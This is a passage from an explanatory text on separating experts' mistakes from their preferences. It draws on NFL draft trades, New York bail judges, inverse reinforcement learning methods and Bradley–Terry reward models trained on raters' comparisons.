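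Sometimes asking is enough to separate error from preference. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that watches people carry a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances. The people may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot says it is unsure how to treat the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. If people now keep well away from the laptop, they cared about it all along. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance. This works for inattention, but it would probably do little for overconfidence, since a general manager is already paying close attention to his forecast.

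### Equal averages, different spreads

None of these tests shows whether a team wants stars for their own sake (the right-tail objective). To find out, a researcher needs to offer the team options with the same average but different spreads. A team that wants stars will prefer the wider spread, while one that cares only about the average will be indifferent.

This test works poorly with real prospects if the team is overconfident. Suppose, as before, that prospects average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Scouts have watched one player often and grade him 70, with an error whose standard deviation is 10. They have rarely watched another and grade him 100, with an error whose standard deviation is 20. The right forecast is 60 for both players, but the second is nearly three times as likely to exceed 75, so a calibrated team that wants stars will prefer him.

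An overconfident team that cares only about the average outcome will also choose the second player. If it thinks the errors in the grades are half their true size, it will forecast 66 for the first player and 75 for the second. The team appears to like risk, but it is underestimating how unreliable the second grade is. The researcher therefore has to measure the team's beliefs first, or offer it gambles with stated odds.

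A researcher can build a suitable gamble from Massey and Thaler's values for different kinds of season. A certain year from a regular starter is worth $4.8 million. A 53 percent chance of a Pro Bowl year, and otherwise a year without starts, is worth about the same on average. A team that would trade the certain year for as little as a 30 percent chance must value the Pro Bowl year at about $13.9 million, not the formula's $8.2 million. Because the team is told the odds, overconfidence about scouting should not affect its answer. To test Brill and Wyner's version of the argument, the researcher would replace the Pro Bowl year with a year from a great quarterback.

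One weakness of the test is that the choices are hypothetical, and people may be bolder with imaginary players than with real ones. The test also wouldn't show whether a general manager wants stars for the team's sake or for his own reputation, though asking the owner the same questions would help.

### The expert's own verdict

A researcher can also ask the expert to reflect on a choice and say whether he would make it again. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in a laboratory in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They gave people an incentive to say which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the rule, which suggests they regarded the original choices as mistakes.

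People do not always revise their choices when they reconsider them. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez used a similar method for economic games and found that most departures from supposedly rational play were preferences. Together, the two results are encouraging for the method, because a procedure that pushed everyone to conform would have produced revisions in both settings.

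However, this evidence is weaker than the rest when the error is overconfidence. A general manager who trusts a scouting report too much will usually still trust it after thinking it over, and will defend the trade. He needs to see his own calibration record before he reconsiders. He should also reconsider before the player's career begins, because if the player fails, he may condemn a trade that was sensible at the time. He also has a reason to defend his choice to protect his reputation, whatever he privately thinks.

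Beshears and colleagues argue that researchers should neither ignore such self-reports nor take them at face value. At one company they describe, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those employees planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. The employees' statements conflict with their behaviour, and deciding which reflects what they want requires a further assumption.

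### Testing judges at scale

Scoring a choice is harder when the outcomes of the rejected options are missing. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid a loan. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It is particularly serious in American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear in court, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to keep him there.

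*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants the program placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

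A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk or been willing to accept it. To distinguish the two, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. The court schedule assigns cases almost at random, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. A strict judge who ranks defendants correctly should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the rest. Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and all of these additional detentions could have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third did.

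The researchers estimated that if judges had followed the program's ranking, they could have cut failures to appear by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed 41.8 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like similar defendants whom judges released.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that the comparison also requires judges to share goals and quality of private information. His method tests each judge separately and allows their goals to differ. He first proves that some assumptions are unavoidable. If every characteristic of a defendant could affect what the judge wants, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, accurate beliefs are compatible with any pattern of decisions. This result is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem,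 but it concerns a judge who knows the odds and chooses well.

Rambachan therefore assumes that some characteristics, such as a defendant's record of missing court, affect only the judge's forecast and not how much the judge minds jailing that person. Rambachan also assumes that cases are randomly assigned to judges, which limits what the missing outcomes could be.

Suppose a strict judge jails 40 of every 100 defendants, and 9 of the 60 released fail to appear. A lenient judge who sees similar defendants jails only 10 of every 100, and 18 of the 90 released fail to appear. If the court had released all 100, between 18 and 28 would have failed to appear, depending on the 10 whom even the lenient judge jailed. Nine of those failures are among the 60 the strict judge released, so between 9 and 19 of the 40 the strict judge jailed would have failed to appear, or at most 47.5 percent.

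Now suppose the strict judge releases some defendants from another group, and 55 percent of them fail to appear. If the groups differ only in characteristics that affect the forecast, no level of caution can justify both decisions. A judge who tolerates a 55 percent risk should have released the first group's jailed defendants, whose risk was lower. Private information, such as what the judge noticed in the courtroom, can't justify the decisions either, because the people released should still be safer on average than those jailed.

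*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Together they decided 243,118 cases, with at least 5,000 each. The table gives the share of judges who failed the test under different assumptions about what may affect their preferences. With 25 judges, one or two might fail by chance, so the right-hand column corrects for the number of tests.

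| What may affect the judge's wants | Share failing | Share failing after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristic of the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

So if the assumptions are right, at least a fifth of these 25 judges made systematic mistakes. The others may have made them too, since the test detects only mistakes that no permitted goal could explain. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted re-arrests as well as failures to appear, at least 64 percent of the judges failed the test.

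The main threat to this result is a characteristic that affects both the risk of missing court and what the judge wants. For example, a judge might dislike jailing people with particular family circumstances, which the data do not record. If those people were also more likely to miss court, the judge would seem to misjudge the risk when they were actually acting out of sympathy. Rambachan and Ludwig accept that they are testing the judges' accuracy and their own assumption together. Their results also predate New York's 2019 bail reforms.

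The judges' error differs from the one that Massey and Thaler attribute to football teams. Judges reacted too little to the differences in risk that the recorded facts predict, so their implied forecasts were too moderate, as measured by the calibration slope. Their clearest mistakes involved defendants at the lowest and highest risk. But they may also have trusted their impressions too much. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and its choices led to better results than the judges' decisions did. Whatever else influenced the judges, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, made their decisions worse. A program that assumed the judges shared the football teams' bias when correcting their use of the record would adjust their forecasts in the wrong direction.

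### What the draft reveals and what it leaves out

The draft largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes because rejected players usually play for a rival, so a researcher can find out how most of them performed without anything like the lenient judges. The evidence is still incomplete, because a player may fail with one team and succeed with another, and a late pick who never gets onto the field cannot prove that his team was wrong about him.

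A researcher who applied Rambachan's test to the draft would still need to separate what teams want from what they use to forecast. The researcher could reasonably assume that teams care about a player's position for itself, but about his running speed only as a clue to how well he will play. If teams took fast quarterbacks early and those quarterbacks did worse than slower ones picked later, a preference for good quarterbacks could not explain the choices. But teams might also want quarterbacks who are exciting to watch, which could explain the choices, so the assumption about speed is open to dispute.

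A choice that looks like an error may still reflect information missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments according to a patient's blood pressure. If the data omit blood pressure, a program may conclude that one treatment is better and that doctors choose wrongly for the quarter of patients who get the other. Benac and colleagues calculate how much missing information it would take to make every choice look optimal. That amount can't settle whether the doctors were right, since the method assumes that they were, but it can show how much unrecorded information someone defending them would have to assume. For the draft, the mixed results on players whom teams traded up for are a more direct check, and they offer little support for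 the idea that teams were acting on information the data omit.

### When economists set a choice aside

Economists who study welfare face a general version of this problem, because they usually treat what people choose as what is good for them. Beshears and colleagues list five signs that a choice may be a poor guide to a person's interests: the person accepted a default, the problem was complicated, the person had little experience of it, someone was marketing one of the options, or the costs and benefits came at different times. Defaults alone can have a large effect. At four companies, between 25 and 43 percent of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 percent when they had to opt out.

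The draft shows several of these signs. Teams bargain from a price list that someone else drew up, which works somewhat like a default. Forecasting a player's career is complicated. A general manager makes few first-round picks and waits years to learn how each one turned out, so he has little useful experience even after a long career. Timing also matters when teams trade this year's picks for next year's. None of this proves an error, but it is a reason to look for one before treating the trades as evidence of what teams want.

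Beshears and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to experienced choosers. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, presumably not because they prefer to pay late. Averaging many people's choices can also help, but only if their errors average close to zero. The paper's example of a shared error is employees who put their retirement savings into their own employer's stock, which workers on average rate as less risky than a diversified fund.

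Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, are much more reluctant to overrule people's choices. By their standard, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes chooses each, the standard does not rank them. A team that always trades up therefore counts as better off for doing so, however badly its players perform. If the team learns the odds in an information experiment and then stops trading up, its choices conflict and the standard no longer ranks the two options. Bernheim and Rangel allow "principled refinements", which could include ignoring the choices the team made before it knew the odds, but someone would have to decide that the informed choices count for more.

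Critics think analysts bring in their own values when they make this decision. Bernheim objects in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that attempts to infer hidden objectives rely on assumptions about how those objectives relate to choices, and that these assumptions may be impossible to verify. For example, an economist who thinks football teams should want wins can call any other motive a bias, and no trade the teams make can prove the economist wrong.

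Kőszegi and Rabin reply that ordinary economics depends on such assumptions too. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death. Economists cannot rule out from her choices alone that she would be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without giving her a choice, so they rely on common sense to reject this possibility. Kőszegi and Rabin add that their method infers a person's goals from her own behaviour, so it respects her values even when it implies that her choices are mistaken.

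The reply works well for mistakes about facts. If a general manager bets that a player will start every game and the player starts none, the analyst needs to assume only that the manager wanted to win the bet. The reply works less well for impatience or regret, where there is no outcome to compare with the person's belief. Beshears and colleagues, for example, describe a model that treats any discounting of the future beyond the risk of death as an error. Under that rule, most of the discount that teams place on future draft picks would count as error because of the analyst's assumption, without any evidence from the teams' behavior.

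The table applies these tests to the main explanations of why teams give up so much for early picks.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The team trusts its scouting too much | The general manager's forecasts have a calibration slope close to one, including for players he did not draft |
| The team forgets that the keenest bidder has usually overestimated the player (the winner's curse) | Players it acquires do as well as others it rated equally highly but did not get |
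| The team overestimates its rivals' interest in the player | The general manager wins his bets about which players rivals will take next as often as he expects |
| The team knows something its rivals do not | Players it trades up for do no better than others chosen at the same point |
| The team wants stars | With stated odds, it does not prefer a better chance of a star to an equally valuable steady player |
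| The general manager is protecting or building his own reputation | The owner, given the same forecasts, makes the same trades |
| The team wants to avoid regret | After reflection, the owner would give up nothing to avoid missing a superstar |
| The team is following the customary price list | It keeps making the same offers after the league adopts a different list |

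## Fitting a reward together with a model of the errors

A programmer who knows something about the expert's errors still has to build that knowledge into the inference. Standard IRL assumes a fixed planner, usually the noisy-rational rule, and infers only the reward function. To allow for overconfidence, the program must also infer part of the planner. Choices alone cannot separate the planner from the reward function, so every method needs some extra information or assumption.

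| Method | What the programmer adds | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Write the bias down and infer its strength | A formula for the bias, with a prior or other data on its strength | The expert makes this kind of error and no other |
| Infer the expert's beliefs from other tasks | Tasks whose reward is known | The expert holds the same beliefs in both kinds of task |
| Learn the whole planner | Thousands of demonstrations | The expert plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either some rewards are known or the expert is close to optimal |
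| Keep every reward function that fits | A limit on how much each expert's errors cost | The limit is not too low |
| Wait for the expert to learn | A long record | The errors fade |

The methods that model the error in detail date from 2015 to 2019. In 2026, researchers added methods that don't need such a model, either by limiting the harm the error does or by waiting for it to fade.

### Writing the bias down

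In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that infers people's preferences when they may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. The program simulates a person with particular tastes, beliefs, and levels of impatience and randomness, and calculates how likely that person is to make each choice. It repeats this for every combination on a grid of possible values, then assigns each combination a probability, giving more weight to those that make the observed choices likely.

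In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person eats out three times, twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian cafe. On the way to the cafe, she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. A program that ignores temptation infers that she prefers donuts. The researchers' program gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the cafe, since someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to make the detour. When the researchers asked 50 people the same question, 54 percent said she preferred the cafe. Both figures are close to even, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence that its inferences are accurate.

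For the drafter in the scouting model, the unknown bias is k_e, the fraction of the way he moves from the average towards the report. Suppose he can pay an extra price c to get the higher-rated of two players whose reports differ by d. If he follows the noisy-rational rule but uses his own forecast, the probability that he pays is

P(pays) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (w × k_e × d − c)))

The program computes the likelihood of a whole record by multiplying together the probability of acceptance for each offer the expert accepted and one minus that probability for each offer he refused. The prices are in known units, so the program can estimate β from how he reacts to them. But w and k_e appear only as a product, so the choices alone don't determine either one. With β = 0.5, a difference of 2 and a price of 8, every expert whose w × k_e is 5 pays 73 percent of the time, whether he is calibrated and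 values talent at 20 or overconfident and values it at 10.

The choice between them therefore depends on the prior, and a prior that looks neutral may favor one of them. Suppose the programmer considers 0.25, 0.5 and 1 equally likely for k_e, and any w from 0 to 40 equally likely. After a long record, the program will give the calibrated expert a probability of about 57 percent, the overconfident one 29 percent, and the one who thinks reports are perfect 14 percent. The trades contain no evidence for this ranking, which arises because a small k_e lets a wider range of w fit the same payments. A prior that treats each doubling of w as equally likely would make the three experts equally probable. Evans and colleagues also used uniform priors, so anyone who adapts their program to the draft should check for this effect.

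Written forecasts solve the problem more convincingly. Each forecast should equal k_e times the report, measured from the average, plus a random error. Adding the forecasts to the likelihood gives it a term that contains k_e but not w, so the program can then find w from the payments.

Even with forecasts, the method fails if the formula leaves out another reason for the payments, such as publicity.

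For years, researchers tested this approach mainly on simulated people. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, applied a version of it to more than 9,000 experimental auctions in which real buyers and sellers could change their offers at any time. They inferred how much each buyer valued the goods together with the buyer's attitude to risk. In their model, a buyer values an uncertain return at roughly

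average return − (γ ÷ 2) × variance of the return

where a positive γ means that the buyer dislikes risk. They first trained a model to predict everyone's bids, then trained a bidding strategy to do as well as possible against those predictions, and finally looked for the valuations and γ that best explained the real bids. The inferred valuations were significantly closer to the real ones than those from earlier methods.

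But Qian and Yu assume that buyers expect the market to behave as it does in the data, which is a form of rational expectations. If a buyer is too sure that prices will fall, he or she will bid low, and the method will infer a low valuation or a taste for risk. To use the method on the draft, a researcher would have to add a parameter for mistaken beliefs and data to estimate it.

### Borrowing beliefs from tasks with known rewards

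If the programmer can watch the expert do a task with a known goal, the expert's actions will reveal his beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally given their own idea of how the world works, which may be wrong. Their program uses a person's actions in tasks with known goals to find the beliefs that best explain those actions. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the reward in a new task.

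A single known task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person always heads for the same target, a belief that every action leads there would explain anything they do. Several targets rule out this explanation, because the person would have to believe that the same action leads to different places.

In simulations, Reddy and colleagues found that their method accurately learned the rewards of people with mistaken beliefs, while standard IRL failed to. A program that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than their method. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

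They also tested the inferred beliefs on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, and the program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player expected the craft to go and fired the thrusters needed to take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. The inferred beliefs evidently helped, but the players may not have held them. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might play much the same way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how a system works but be unable to plan with that knowledge.

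A team could try this method by running a contest that pays its expert 2 for each unit of talent in the players he selects. If he will give up 2 of his winnings to get the higher-rated of two players whose reports differ by 2, then 2 × k_e × 2 = 2, so k_e is 0.5. His payments in the draft then imply that w = 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10. This result depends on him being equally overconfident in the contest and the draft. If he is more careful in the contest and moves only 0.4 of the way towards the reports, the estimate of w will be 12.5.

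### Learning the whole planner

A programmer who doesn't know what form the bias takes could try to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns an action for every position. They could train the network to match an expert's actions when the rewards were known, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's actions matched the expert's.

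They tried two algorithms, both of which assume that the expert plans in the same way in similar tasks. Algorithm 1 trains the network on tasks with known rewards, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards in the other tasks. Algorithm 2 needs no known rewards but assumes that the expert is close to optimal. It trains the network on a simulated optimal planner, infers provisional rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the expert. Starting from an optimal planner makes the algorithm less likely to settle on the reversed explanation, in which the expert is trying to do as badly as possible.

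Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated travellers in 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Moves sometimes went wrong. The overconfident traveller overestimated the chance that each move would have its most likely result, and so took risky short cuts. The table shows the reward a program could collect by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

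| How the program models the expert | Overconfident | Overconfident, with random errors | Average of 12 simulated experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87.5 | 7.0 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 70.7 | 84.1 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 82.1 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

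Both algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption, but the gain was small for overconfident experts. Algorithm 1 did worse than the better fixed assumption in both cases, despite having more information, while Algorithm 2 did about as well as that assumption. The advantage of Algorithm 2 is that the programmer doesn't have to know in advance whether the expert makes random errors, which matters a great deal if assuming wrongly would result in a score of 7.

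The neural network was a larger source of error than the bias. For an optimal expert, an exact planning method recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, while both algorithms recovered a little under 90 percent. The exact method recovered 97.5 percent for the overconfident expert without random errors, although it made no allowance for overconfidence. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well because, if the expert eventually reaches the best square, the program learns where that square is, which is nearly all the information it needs. The grid is therefore an easy test for a program meant for the draft, where an overconfident team may well know which of two players is better and still be badly wrong about how much to give up for him.

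A method can predict behaviour well without recovering the reward, so prediction alone is not enough to judge such methods. In the bottom row of the table, Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point recovered almost none of the reward. Yet it was the best at predicting the overconfident traveller's moves in new grids, getting 73 percent right, compared with 60 to 64 percent for the other versions that used the network. This can happen because errors in the planner and the reward function can cancel out, even on new tasks.

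The amount of data is another obstacle. Each algorithm used 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. Nathanson's record contains 856 draft trades from four decades, and nobody knows the true reward for any of them.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The programmer can also accept a set of possible reward functions instead of looking for a single one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this without modeling the expert's error. The programmer specifies a limit on how much reward each expert loses by behaving imperfectly, and the method keeps every reward function under which the loss stays within that limit, called the feasible reward set. If several experts share a goal, the method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every expert's limit, so adding an expert can shrink the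 set or leave it unchanged.

In a simplified version for the scouting model, the programmer declares a limit on how far the expert's payment can be from the right one. The right payment for a difference of 2 is 0.25 × 2 × w, or half of w. If the expert pays 10 and the limit is 5, w must lie between 10 and 30. If a second team with the same goal pays 6 and its limit is 2, w must lie between 8 and 16. Together, the two payments narrow the range to between 10 and 16.

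The true value, 10, is only just inside that range. If the programmer had declared that the first expert was within 3 of the right payment, the range would have been 14 to 26, which would have excluded the true value no matter how many more trades followed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that programmers may not know the right limits. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results.

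The method works best when experts make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested it on a grid with 20 hidden short cuts, using demonstrators who each knew only one. They scored the truly best behaviour under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the best possible score, so zero was perfect. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. For a standard form of IRL based on noisy rationality, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them usually took the long way round.

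In a second experiment, they trained a small language model on five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The trained model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the standard method and 50 percent for guessing.

Earlier work on feasible reward sets assumed at least one optimal expert. Kim and colleagues prove that a sufficient variety of imperfect experts can substitute for an optimal one. Football teams may not be varied enough. If ten more teams pay 10 for a difference of 2, each with a limit of 5, the range for w remains 10 to 30. This is still better than standard IRL, where confidence that w was 20 would steadily increase.

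A program that has to act may need to choose a single reward function from the set, which requires a further assumption. The set always includes a reward function that gives every outcome the same value, so under it nobody can make a mistake. To avoid choosing this one, Kim and colleagues select the reward function that most clearly separates the experts from a deliberately poor baseline.

### Waiting for the expert to learn

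An expert who sees the results of his choices may become less overconfident. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a program can infer from the actions of someone who is still learning, without access to the rewards that follow.

How much a program can infer about a person's values depends on how the person learns. If the program can assume only that the learner's average regret per choice eventually shrinks to zero, it can do nearly as well as the learner by copying the learner's most recent choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find out how good the other options are, because a learner who has settled on the best option no longer reveals whether the second best is nearly as good or much worse.

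The program can infer more if the learner follows the noisy-rational rule, using estimates that approach the true rewards. Such a learner keeps choosing worse options occasionally, but less often the worse they are. The program looks for the rewards that would produce the observed frequencies. The program's average error shrinks to zero as the record grows, because the learner's early mistakes make up less and less of the record.

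A program for the draft needs this second result because it must estimate how much more one player is worth than another. In the scouting model, suppose k_e falls from 0.5 to the correct 0.25 as the expert learns. His payments for a difference of 2 fall from 10 to 5, and a program that assumes he is now calibrated correctly infers from the later payments that w is 10. If he stops learning when k_e is 0.4, he pays 8, and under the same assumption the program infers that w is 16. The fall in his payments could also mean that the team now values talent less.

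General managers get too little feedback to learn quickly, and Massey and Thaler judged that the league had not learned enough. A program that assumed the managers had finished learning would therefore still overestimate how much teams value early picks.

### When the error model is wrong

No error model will be exactly right, so a programmer needs to know how quickly the results get worse as the model becomes less accurate. In the simulations reported in *Human irrationality*, a program started with 64 equally likely reward functions and observed a biased chooser. If it assumed the chooser was noisily rational, it could do worse, on a measure of the probability it gave to the true reward function, than if it had observed nothing. Approximate models did much better. In many cases, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy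 rationality.

The same paper explains why a biased expert can be more informative than a rational one. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned far ahead merged in the same way regardless of how much he cared about speed. A shortsighted driver merged if he cared little about speed, but drove off the road to overtake if he cared a lot. Watching the shortsighted driver gave the program about half of the information it needed to identify his reward function, while watching the driver who planned ahead gave it almost none. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) similarly reports that a person's preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain. For example, a judge who is certain that a defendant will return to court may release him regardless of how much weight the judge gives to each kind of mistake.

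Overconfidence has this effect in the scouting model. Suppose, as before, that payments for a difference of 2 vary with a standard deviation of 4. If k_e is known, one payment from the overconfident expert gives an estimate of w with a standard deviation of 4 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 4, compared with 4 ÷ (0.25 × 2) = 8 for a calibrated expert. The overconfident expert reacts more strongly to every report, so his payments give more information about how much he values talent, and a quarter as many of them are enough to estimate w equally well.

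The simulations give mixed support for expecting this elsewhere. Optimistic choosers were the most informative of all, but among choosers who misjudged their control over events, those who underestimated it were the most informative. The benefit also depends on a precise model of the bias.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the one the program infers. The construction is contrived, though, because the person departs from the model only at the exact actions that happen to be in the data.

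They also prove a more encouraging result for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the model and the real behaviour

The number c measures how sharply a choice favours one reward over similar ones. The result requires c to be positive, which rules out the contrived construction. In the scouting model, a program that sets k_e to 0.45 when the true value is 0.5 will infer a w of 11.1 from a long record, a squared error of 1.2. One that treats the expert as calibrated will infer 20, a squared error of 100. The bound equals the actual error in both cases. So each improvement in the estimate of k_e makes the inferred value more accurate, but the bound does not keep the error small when the programmer's model is badly wrong.

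Hong and colleagues found the same gradual pattern in simulations, including one where travellers underestimated their chance of slipping into danger. They also recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and built a model of the players' behaviour. The closer the program's assumptions came to that model, the more accurately it inferred where the players were trying to land. This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only the landing pad's position, which is a single number.

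*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) is much more pessimistic. It proves that, for a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small mistakes about the expert's behaviour, discount factor or environment remove any guarantee of an accurate reward. The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function and that small changes in it have regular effects on choices. The scouting model meets both conditions once k_e is known. A full account of what a team wants would include many things that trades hardly affect, and the pessimistic result is probably the better guide in that case.

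In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which mistakes in the model are harmless, meaning that the program still ends up with a reward function that ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true one. They prove that two reward functions give the same ranking only if they differ in a few limited ways. One may be a positive multiple of the other. They may differ by amounts that cancel out over time, like the points for requesting trade talks in the earlier example. Or they may distribute reward differently among the possible results of an action, with the same average.

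A mistake about β can be less serious than a mistake about overconfidence. A wrong β multiplies every reward by the same number, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Overconfidence doubles the inferred value of talent but not the value of money, so the program pays too much for talent. The doubling would make no difference if the program were only choosing between two players who cost the same.

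### Checking the method before using it

Nobody knows a real general manager's true w, so a programmer has to start by checking the scouting model on simulated experts. The checks could go as follows.

1. Simulate an overconfident expert with w = 10 and k_e = 0.5, and a calibrated one with w = 20 and k_e = 0.25. Give each about as many trades as the real record contains. Their payments will follow the same pattern, so from payments alone the method should return a range that includes both values. If it returns a narrow range, the precision comes from the prior.
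2. Add as many simulated forecasts, bets or contest results as the programmer could realistically collect. The method should now infer about 10 for the overconfident expert and about 20 for the calibrated one. A method that infers 10 for both is correcting an error that the second expert does not make.
3. Simulate errors that the method does not model, such as the winner's curse or a habit of following the price list, and record how far the inferred w is from the truth.
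4. Score the inferred reward itself. Shah and colleagues' best predictor of moves would have passed a test of predictions while recovering almost none of the reward.
5. Use the fitted model to predict the real expert's choices in a setting where his bias should be different, and write the predictions down before looking at those choices.

Villin and colleagues offer a useful way to choose that setting. Their program selects settings where demonstrations should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that matter elsewhere and that the existing data leave uncertain. For the draft, that means a setting in which an overconfident expert and a calibrated one would behave differently.

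Better scouts would provide one, but the results could be hard to interpret. In the earlier example of improved scouting, a calibrated expert with w = 20 would pay 20 for a difference of 2, and the overconfident expert would pay 10 or 15, depending on whether he adjusted his beliefs. A payment of 20 would count strongly against the model of an overconfident expert. A payment of 15 would fit that model, but would also fit an expert with w = 20 who had become underconfident.

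Players whose talent is already well known make a cleaner test, because what an expert pays for them depends almost entirely on w. Veterans with long records are the closest real case. Massey and Thaler's comparison of trade prices with veterans' pay is only a rough version of this test, since some of the original error may remain in that pay.

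## Reward models trained on experts' comparisons

A general manager's payments show how much more he will pay for one player than for another. The raters who help train a language model reveal less, because they usually only pick the better of two replies. A reward model has to infer how much better a reply is from how consistently raters pick it. If the raters are all overconfident about the same thing, they will pick the same reply more often than they should, and the reward model will score it too highly.

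### The Bradley–Terry rule

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry rule, which is the noisy-rational rule for two options with β set at 1. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains how developers fit the rule. They alter a language model so that it outputs a single score for each reply, then adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

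−ln P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

This is logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Adding 10 to the score of every reply to the same question would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose 100 experts compare two answers to a medical question and 90 of them pick A. The choices are most probable when P = 0.9, so the fitted gap is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. But perhaps A cites a study that all the experts trust too much. If they weighed the study correctly, other differences between the answers would sway more of them, and they would split 60 to 40 in favor of A. The gap should then be ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, less than a fifth of the fitted one.

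The reward model still correctly puts A above B. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank replies in the right order. If overconfidence stretched every gap by the same factor, it would not change the ranking, just as a wrong β would not. But experts do not overtrust all evidence equally. Suppose a third answer, C, is better than B by 1, for a reason the experts weigh correctly. With B at 0, the scores should be 0.41 for A and 1 for C. The fitted scores are 2.20 for A and 1 for C, so a chatbot trained on them will learn to give A even though C is better.

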